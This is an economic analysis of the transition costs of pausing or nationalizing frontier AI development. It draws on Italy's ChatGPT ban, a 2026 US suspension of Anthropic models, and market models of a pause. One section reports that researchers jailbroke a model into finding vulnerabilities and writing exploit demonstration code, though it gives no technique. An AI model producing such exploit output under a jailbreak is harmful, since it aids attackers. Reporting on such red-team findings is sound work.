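# The transition costs of pausing or nationalizing AI development

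## What would a pause or a government takeover of AI involve, and what counts as a transition cost?

Governments worried about the risks of artificial intelligence could pause its development or take over the companies that develop it. Either step would have transition costs, which are losses caused by the change itself, such as idle machines and researchers, or customers losing a service on which they had built their work. Whether the world would be better off under the new arrangement is a separate question, and a policy can be good or bad regardless of how large its transition costs are.

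Proposals to pause or nationalize AI development mostly concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model, a company runs many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts its training data well. This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and further training then turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both happen in data centers, largely on the same kinds of chip, which strongly affects the transition costs of a halt.

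The line between training and inference has become less clear. *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, by Muppidi, reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs the data center team for OpenAI's Stargate project, said the company's models are now essentially always in training. OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point. An order to stop training would now also affect the steady improvement of products already on sale, and someone would have to define where maintenance ends and training begins.

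### What each measure would stop

A pause usually means a temporary halt to large training runs, though the word also covers halts to releases or construction. To pause training, a government would set a threshold of computing power and forbid runs above it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats such limits separately from limits on inference, which authorities might impose to prevent misuse or to keep AI systems from automating AI research unchecked. If only training is halted, companies can keep serving customers and earning money with existing models, and the halt disrupts only the use of chips and the work of people assigned to the next model.

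A ban on releases lets a company finish a model but not sell it, so the ban takes effect after the company has spent the training budget. An order to withdraw a released model directly affects the model's users, as the US order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models did.

Halting data center construction works much more slowly. It affects builders, utilities and equipment makers first, while companies keep training models in the facilities they have. It may also backfire. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's manual on economic analysis (EPA 2024), strict rules for new plants can lead owners to keep older, dirtier equipment. A ban on new data centers would similarly give companies a reason to run old, less efficient ones for longer.

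Nationalization transfers a company's ownership or operating control to the state, but the company's work can continue. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, describe a "US National Project" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In this scenario, the government races to build advanced AI itself, which they consider extremely dangerous. The chips would be used at least as much as before, and the disruption would fall on staff, contracts and customers. Soft nationalization stops short of a takeover. The state gains control piece by piece through licences, contracts, orders or the public equity stakes that some have proposed.

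Barnett and Scher favor an eventual global halt on AI development and deployment, which might last decades. Among its drawbacks, they list that it would be hard to implement, would be incomplete as a strategy, and would slow the benefits from AI, but they do not list the transition costs of stopping.

By late 2026 several of these measures existed in law or in draft. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, which covers those that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) also counted restrictive bills in fourteen state legislatures. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national stop to building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes AI legislation (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*). In September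 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The leading laboratories had asked in July for a coordinated slowdown. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

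### What separates a transition cost from other losses

The EPA defines transition costs as the extra short-term costs that firms and consumers may bear while the economy adjusts to a new equilibrium. Its modest examples include training workers on new equipment, searching for a new job, and paying more for devices that are scarce at first. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) makes a related distinction between one-off and recurrent costs. Both manuals address ordinary regulation, which is much less disruptive than a sudden halt to an industry's main activity. Their definitions still apply reasonably well, but the measuring tools may not, since the EPA concedes that economists know more about long-run equilibria than about how economies move between them, and that the usual models typically ignore costs in the very near term.

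Delay cost is the benefit that people lose because a useful technology arrives later than it would have. If AI would have helped chemists find a drug in 2028 and they find it in 2029, patients bear a year of delay cost, however smoothly the pause began and ended. Abruptness drives much of the transition cost; length drives the delay cost. (Idle machines belong under transition cost and also grow with length, so the split is not perfectly clean.)

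Lasting compliance costs are the continuing costs of following the new rules, such as audits, licence applications and on-site inspections. They can include slower growth. The EPA cites work by the economists William Pizer and Raymond Kopp in which reduced investment added as much as 40 percent to the cost of the large American clean air and water laws of the 1970s, compared with an estimate for a single point in time. A six-month pause that left no rules behind would create few such costs.

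Some losses are transfers, meaning that another party gains the same amount. If a customer leaves one AI company for an equally good rival, the first company's shareholders lose money, the second's gain it, and society loses only the trouble of switching. The EPA excludes transfers from social cost. The Commission does too, but it also asks officials to report who gains and who loses. That seems right, because the losers may fight a pause as hard as if no one had gained from their loss.

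Gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide to transition costs. If a rule made companies scrap working chips and buy different ones, the purchases would count as investment and raise GDP, even though the scrapped chips would be a loss to the country.

### The kinds of transition cost

Stranded capital is equipment or buildings that lose their value because a rule ends their intended use. The loss is the value of the work the equipment would still have done, minus whatever it can earn in another use or as scrap. It excludes the purchase price, which is spent with or without the rule. The size of the loss depends heavily on how the rule is designed. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, points out that current AI chips can either train or run a model, so they would still have a use if only training were halted. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of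 Montreal who campaigns for a pause, would replace existing chips with "inference-only" ones that can only run approved models. That would make secret training much harder but strand a large stock of working hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page by If Anyone Builds It on how a global halt could work, considers keeping existing chips in use under monitoring, which would strand less hardware but require more monitoring.

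When staff are idle, the loss is the work they would otherwise have done. Any pay they still receive is a transfer from the company. If the company lays them off, the size of the loss depends on how soon they find work of similar value. *Public Policy-Induced Changes in Employment*, an article on how to value such changes, identifies two situations that create additional social costs: wages cannot adjust when demand is weak, or workers cannot borrow to get through a gap. Electricians in a town that depends on one large construction site might face both, while AI researchers in 2026 probably face neither. Stopping training also does not always leave people idle. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

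Users lose service when a model disappears, and they lose more if they get no warning. Companies regularly retire old models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls on running models, reports that OpenAI gives notice by email and on a public page before a retirement, with a transition window, and that Amazon's cloud platform offers help with migration. A hospital or software firm that gets no notice must find a substitute quickly. Its loss is the difference between the old service and the next best one, plus the labor of switching.

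Some of the cost of breaking a contract is a transfer, since a cancellation fee only moves money from one party to another. But the European Commission counts renegotiating contracts and switching suppliers as real costs. Long agreements tie together data centers, power plants and chip orders, so a pause or takeover could require a lot of renegotiation.

Financial spillover is harm that spreads through credit and investment to businesses outside AI. For example, when AI chips lose value, a bank that holds them as collateral might turn down a sound loan for a factory. The real loss is the factory that doesn't get built. Adding the fall in the chips' value would be double counting, because it reflects the lost work the chips would have done, which is already counted.

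Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that the restriction does not reach. It adds costs, because companies build again in a worse location, and unlike the other transition costs, it also removes some of the safety that the pause was meant to provide. Restart cost is the time, money and skill needed to resume work after a halt. It depends heavily on how many experienced people have left. A restart can also go too fast, because chips that pile up during a pause form a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that allows unusually rapid progress once the pause ends.

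### A worked example

If a new law forced Halden AI, an invented company, to stop training for six months, most of its losses would come from its computers, which do training work worth $100 million a month after electricity costs. During the halt, Halden rents half of them to another firm for inference at $40 million a month, which is $10 million less than that half was worth in training. The other half sits idle, losing $50 million a month. Halden also loses $5 million a month in the work of researchers for whom it has no other task. The halt therefore costs $65 million a month, or $390 million over six months.

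However, Halden had already planned to stop training for two of those months to repair its security, and would have used its machines and staff the same way during that time. So $130 million of the loss would have occurred anyway, and $260 million is due to the law. The longer stop adds $40 million to the cost of restarting, and lawyers cost $10 million. Halden also pays a builder $90 million to cancel an order, and the builder immediately finds equally good work. Halden loses another $600 million in profit when some customers leave for a rival that the law does not bind, and the rival serves them as well as Halden would have. Halden's shares lose $2 billion in value on the day the law passes.

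| Item | Amount | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and staff idle or less useful, beyond the planned stop | $260 million | Transition cost |
| Extra restart work | $40 million | Transition cost |
| Lawyers | $10 million | Transition cost |
| The same losses during the planned two months | $130 million | Would have occurred anyway |
| Payment to the builder | $90 million | Transfer |
| Profit that moves to the rival | $600 million | Transfer |
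| Rest of the fall in share value | $1 billion | Investors' forecast; not added |
| Remaining customers' four-month wait for the next model | $200 million | Delay cost |

The transition cost is $310 million, less than a sixth of the $2 billion fall in share value. Halden's shareholders bear this cost and the two transfers, for a total loss of $1 billion. The other $1 billion of the fall reflects what investors expect from later halts and permanent audits. Those may turn out to be real costs, but they are not costs of this halt. Adding the full $2 billion to the other rows would count half of it twice.

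The rent that Halden receives is a transfer from its tenant, but the inference work that the machines do reduces society's loss, and the rent is a fair measure of that work's value. The $200 million of delay cost covers only what customers would have gained beyond the price of the new model, because the price is already included in the value of the training work.

The result depends on the assumptions. If Halden finds no tenant and all its computers stand idle, the transition cost rises to $470 million. If the law also binds the rival, most of the $600 million transfer disappears and Halden's shares fall less, but the delay cost grows because neither company's customers get a newer model.

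### The baseline, and what history can supply

The EPA and the European Commission count only the costs a measure adds to what would have happened without it, as Halden's planned two-month stop illustrates. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the amount of development halted by the New York order, which is different from the order's cost. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects were already seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch, and some of them would have waited in any case. Developers may build others a year later or in another state. The headline figure does not show the cost that remains after accounting for these projects.

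The correction can also add costs. The EPA allows analysts to count steps that firms take in expectation of a rule as part of that rule's cost. If a laboratory freezes hiring or rushes a training run because it expects Congress to pass a pause, the resulting cost counts as a cost of the pause, even though it comes before the pause does. "No intervention" may also be the wrong baseline. Barnett and Scher doubt that light regulation can last once AI matters to national security. If they are right, the choice is between an early measure and a later one that governments might impose in worse conditions.

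Most of the hard figures on abrupt change come from past shutdowns, moratoria and takeovers, which are only partly comparable to AI. One difference is that AI changes faster. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An oil field holds the same oil after a six-month halt, but a model released six months late has to compete with newer ones, unless the halt also applied to competitors. Older cases may therefore understate what a company loses when it stops alone.

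AI development depends on a few developers and a few chip suppliers, so a government can reach all of them quickly, but there aren't many small producers to make up for lost output. The EPA notes that a given rule does more harm through lost output where a seller has market power, so evidence from industries with many competitors probably understates the costs for AI.

The flexibility of the equipment, by contrast, should reduce the transition cost. A reactor that a government shuts down has no other use, but the owner of a training cluster can switch it to inference if there is enough demand. Halden found a tenant at four-fifths of the old value because it was the only seller. If every laboratory had to offer its training chips at once, the price would probably be much lower.

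## What happened when governments abruptly cut off access to AI systems?

Italy cut off access to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and the United States cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. The Pentagon also barred the US military and its contractors from using Anthropic's models for defense work. None of these orders stopped a company from training models, so they are mostly evidence about what users lose and how quickly they adapt.

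### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak.

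The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the power to halt AI systems, cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. The paper adds that the government had neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

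The order applied to foreign nationals, but it also stopped service to Americans. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe cites this rule as the reason that nationality drove the shutdown. Access for a French engineer in Boston required a license, just as it did for a customer in Paris. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

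Business customers made the problem harder because their software often passes requests to a model on behalf of employees or clients whom Anthropic never deals with directly. Another law firm's client guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that such indirect use can also count as an export. With more notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check for at least some customers.

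The government said it feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had first asked Amodei to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and that he had declined. The fear of jailbreaks had some basis. Wheatley quotes Xander Davies of the UK's AI security institute, whose team found a jailbreak within hours of getting access and extended it over two more days to some multi-step attacks.

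Anthropic objected that the Amazon technique revealed only minor flaws that weaker models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. These results suggest that the order removed little risk, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

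Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos 5 was still open only to American organizations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

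In return, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. These are lasting compliance costs, separate from the cost of the interruption. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. That sounds much like licensing, though the president's executive order earlier in June had described such reviews as voluntary.

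### What customers lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had access for only three days before it was cut off. The trade publication CXM (2026) reported a complaint by the British member of parliament Alistair Carns that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying, companies were testing and hospitals were piloting. These are early stages of use, and few organizations could have come to depend on the model so quickly. The main exception was probably software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model, which could have failed even where nobody had decided to rely on Fable 5.

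Anthropic's other models stayed available. The best of them, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks. It also cost half as much, at $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output compared with $50 for Fable 5.

Companies also had to do the work of switching models. The research firm Gartner advised them not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its older models. It recommended choosing a substitute for each task, possibly from OpenAI or Google, and pausing any task for which lower quality was unacceptable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to check whether their own policies, promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations required a review before they switched. For a bank or a hospital, such reviews may have been more of a burden than using a slightly weaker model for 19 days.

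*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who had used Fable 5 through four periods: before its release, while it was available, during the suspension and after its return. It compared their merge rate, the share of a developer's proposed code changes that a project accepts, with that of developers who never used Fable 5. The study's overall conclusion, stated in its title, also draws on eight ordinary model upgrades. That conclusion is consistent with the suspension causing a small loss, but the merge rate could miss some of the damage. A developer who saved the hardest jobs for Fable 5 and postponed them for 19 days would have had fewer changes to propose, and possibly just as high a share accepted.

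Fortune (2026) suggested in mid-June that the cutoff might also make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model and lead foreign customers to move toward suppliers in their own countries. OpenAI did limit its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers later that month, but because the administration asked it to. It is less clear whether many foreign customers left. Those who did would have had few suppliers to choose from outside the United States and China.

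### The Pentagon's designation and what Anthropic told investors

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, and in early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Fortune (2026) reports that the military had to stop using the models and that defense contractors could not use them for government contracts.

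The courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

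The main public evidence on the financial effects is Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warned that export controls like those of June could return. Nolan adds that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the Pentagon dispute, or demand extra contractual protection.

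These are warnings about what could happen, and companies have a legal incentive to make such lists long, so the passages are weak evidence of how much Anthropic lost. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, more than two months after the designation. The government also did not fully separate from Anthropic, since federal agencies were among the organizations it cleared for Mythos 5 in June. Sales that moved to an equally good rival were a transfer between companies, so the cost of the transition is the work of replacing Claude and whatever contractors must do to keep it out of their government work while using it elsewhere.

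FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reran one forecaster's financial model of Anthropic a few days after the June order. The median forecast of annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion because the fastest-growing product, the coding tool Claude Code, ran on models that the order did not cover. The chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by then fell from about 88 to 78 percent, and the pessimistic end of its forecast market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the government lifted the order, that value recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its share offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the model had predicted. The forecast is one person's judgment, but it seems reasonable that a short outage would mostly change the worst cases.

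### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On March 30, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The next day OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, and neighboring countries kept access, so economists could isolate the effects of losing access more easily than usual.

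*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the effects of Italy's ban on ChatGPT using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in activity among about 1,800 Italian users with the change among about 6,400 users in Austria and France. On the first two business days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organization were about 50 percent less likely to publish a software release. The effect disappeared over the next three business days. There was no effect among users without an affiliation or on broader measures of activity.

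The economists have since replaced that paper, and its 50 percent figure should no longer be used as an estimate of the ban's effect. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days before and after the ban. It finds no significant overall effect on output, except on closing issues, which are reported bugs or other tasks. The chance that an Italian user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 percent.

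Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two business days without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists classed users as less experienced if their accounts dated from 2017 or later, which is a crude measure. One possible reason for the result is that ChatGPT was often wrong at the time. In a test the economists cite, it answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. It may also have been a distraction. Models in 2026 are far better at programming, so less experienced users probably wouldn't do more without them now.

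Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use. The 2025 research survey *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* lists evasion among the limits of their study, along with the ban's short duration and the fact that not every developer used ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban.

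Evasion was probably harder in offices, where employers often restrict VPNs. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI and published fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The results for programmers covered only a few days, so the analyst study is better evidence that a ban can disrupt professional work for weeks.

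### The share prices of exposed Italian firms

An earlier paper by the same team, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger effect in the stock market. It paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the European Union and the United Kingdom. It classed information companies and professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many of their tasks. During the ban, shares in highly exposed Italian firms did about 9 percent worse than the comparison implied. Losses were larger among small and young firms. Prices did not rebound noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

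Losing a chatbot for four weeks is unlikely to have cost these firms 9 percent of their value. A company that trades at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it missed a month's profit. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors lost confidence in the long-run prospects of AI-exposed firms in Italy. If so, most of the fall happened because investors expected later restrictions, not because of the losses from this one.

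The figure also depends on what happened abroad. In the same analysis, exposed firms elsewhere in Europe beat less exposed ones by 4.7 percent, so more than half of the gap reflects gains that Italian firms missed. Exposed Italian firms lagged less exposed Italian firms by about 4 percent, or 5.5 percent in a simpler comparison of two groups of shares. The team also checked whether exposed firms simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy, and found that they did not underperform after Moody's, a credit rating agency, lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in 2022.

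### How much of this applies to a long halt in training

The first costs of a training halt would come from idle chips and researchers, and neither the June order nor the Italian ban left many chips or researchers idle. Users would be affected only later, when they had to do without a better model that would otherwise have been released.

The two cases are more informative about orders to withdraw models, though both were probably less disruptive than a broad withdrawal would be today. Users lost Fable 5 after three days and ChatGPT after four months. A company that has rebuilt its work around a model over two years would find switching much harder. Good substitutes also remained available in both cases, and an order covering every frontier model would remove them.

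People also expected access to return. Italians widely assumed that ChatGPT would come back, and soon after the June order, FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable 5's return was July 22. A business that expects a short interruption can postpone some work and put up with a weaker tool. If it expects to wait two years, it may cancel contracts, lay off staff or redesign its product, which costs more at first but reduces the loss in each later month. Multiplying the cost of a short outage by the length of a long one could therefore overestimate or underestimate the cost of the long one.

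Evading a training halt would also work differently. Italians could use a VPN because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. A VPN would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off everywhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws a related contrast with American export controls on encryption, which largely collapsed by 2000 because people could copy the software at almost no cost. A company that wanted to escape a training halt would need a large cluster of chips in another country. Arranging that would take far longer than setting up a VPN, but the work might not come back when the halt ended.

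The Italian evidence is weakest as a guide to effects on the wider economy. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole, but Italy was mainly a user of AI. A halt in the United States would hit the companies that build AI and their investors.

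## What would a halt to frontier AI training do to markets and the economy?

AI companies and their suppliers now spend enough to affect total US economic output. Bank of America forecasts that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that own the largest data centers, will spend about $795 billion on capital investment in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That would be a larger share than railroads, highways or telecommunications took in their booms.

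A halt to training would put only part of this spending at risk, because the same data centers also run inference. But customers commit money before they use the machines. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026), and it was counting on that cash to help pay its bills. A developer that could no longer train would have to pay for machines it needed less or try to get out of the contract, and losing that contract would leave a company like CoreWeave short of money.

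### Why the boom has added little to US GDP

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that data centers have raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to compare actual GDP with what it would have been if spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

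Other estimates are much larger, including one of Furman's own. In the first half of 2025, information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP but 92 percent of its growth. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. In the same Fortune article, Furman guessed that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced enough growth elsewhere to offset about half of the loss. AI investment would then account for a little under half of total growth. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, also attributes a large share of US growth to AI-related investment.

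Imports explain most of the difference. GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and buys $75 million of the equipment abroad, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million. The 92 percent figure includes the full $100 million of investment without subtracting the imports, which are recorded separately in the accounts. Furman's newer estimate assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports. That spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and subtracting about 1 point for imported equipment leaves roughly 0.3 points.

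The two figures also measure different things. One is a share of growth over six months, and a modest amount of investment can supply most of the growth when the economy hardly grows. The 0.3 percent is the cumulative effect on the level of GDP since mid-2024. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year over that time, data centers supplied about a fifteenth of the growth. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, put the effect on GDP at about 0.5 percentage points by the second quarter of 2025, but they also counted power construction, software, and research and development.

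The rise in AI share prices has affected the economy about as much as data center construction has. Furman estimates that together they have raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Because the Federal Reserve's model is roughly symmetric, losing both would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, not enough to cause a recession. This scenario assumes a larger loss of investment than a training halt would cause, since some data center construction would continue for inference. But it may understate how quickly the shock would hit, and Furman himself warns that the estimate comes from a single model.

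The low American figure also leaves out losses in other countries. A canceled order for foreign chips barely changes US GDP, but the supplier still loses the sale. When AI shares fell in early December, Asian stock markets had the steepest losses in the world because AI companies make up a larger share of those markets, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A global estimate of the transition cost would have to include foreign suppliers' losses.

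### A model of a two-year pause

The most detailed attempt to estimate how a pause would affect markets is a May 2026 post by Peter McCluskey, an investor, on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He wanted to know what a pause would do to his own investments and how much political opposition it would meet.

In McCluskey's scenario, an international agency severely limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Some of the idle computing power goes to inference, since cheaper computing attracts more users. The restrictions also slow other high-performance computing by 15 percent, because regulators cannot perfectly separate dangerous research from harmless work. After the pause, moderate regulation keeps progress at half the unrestricted rate.

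The median results for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are as follows.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
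| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

In McCluskey's forecast, more than half of the first-year recovery comes from companies outside AI. He assumes that investors briefly overreact, partly because some have borrowed to buy shares and must sell when prices fall. He also predicts that AI companies would compete less for capital during the pause, leaving interest rates at about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent.

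McCluskey then changed his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Range tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Regulation after the pause | Weak to aggressive | 24.5% to 30.3% |
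| Length of the pause | One to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| Easy uses of AI still to come | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |

In McCluskey's model, a four-year pause does hardly more damage than a one-year pause because most of the loss comes after the pause ends. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with the pause and the later regulation, compared with $201 trillion without them. Between 2028 and 2040 the lost revenue adds up to about $543 trillion before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of it falls in the two years of the pause. The model is therefore mainly an estimate of what investors would lose from a decade of slower progress after the pause. Those are lasting costs of the new regime, so very little of the $20 trillion fall in share values would count as a transition cost. McCluskey did not test a pause that ends with no new rules, and even his weakest regulation holds progress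 to 75 percent of the unrestricted rate.

The results also depend on the assumption that, without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey presents this as a guess about what markets will believe in 2028, and none of his sensitivity tables vary it directly. The accompanying figure of $201 trillion in AI revenue is about six times current US GDP. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman expects annual growth in labor productivity to rise only from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent and rejects talk of 10 percent. If investors in 2028 agree with Furman, a pause would remove much less expected growth from AI share prices. McCluskey also assumes that prices before the pause are not a bubble.

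The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion, given alongside the $20 trillion fall in the market, cannot be right. It is more than 20 times the $37 trillion that the AI companies in the first table are worth before the pause, and shareholders cannot lose more than they own. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's present value of lost AI revenue, which is $112 trillion. The program seems to have taken that sum, which already covered many years of sales, and multiplied it as if it were one year's sales. The percentage falls evidently come from a separate calculation, so this error need not affect them, but for the same reason the enormous revenue losses do not support them.

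The 27.8 percent figure is therefore one careful investor's judgment. The direction and the ranking of the groups are plausible, since laboratories and chip makers depend most on new training. McCluskey concludes that losses of this size would create medium-sized political pressure to weaken a pause, which seems reasonable even if the true fall were half as large. The model does not include the value of any risk that the pause removes.

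### How a fall in share prices reaches spending, credit and jobs

A fall in share prices can change how people use machines and skills, even though it destroys neither by itself. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research organization in Washington, says that when people's shares rise in value, they spend part of the gain. They would presumably cut back after a loss. If shareholders spent 2 cents less a year for each dollar they lost, McCluskey's one-year loss of $12.7 trillion would reduce spending by about $250 billion, or three-quarters of a percent of current US GDP. The 2 cents is only an illustration, and some of the lost spending would have gone on imports or taken place abroad.

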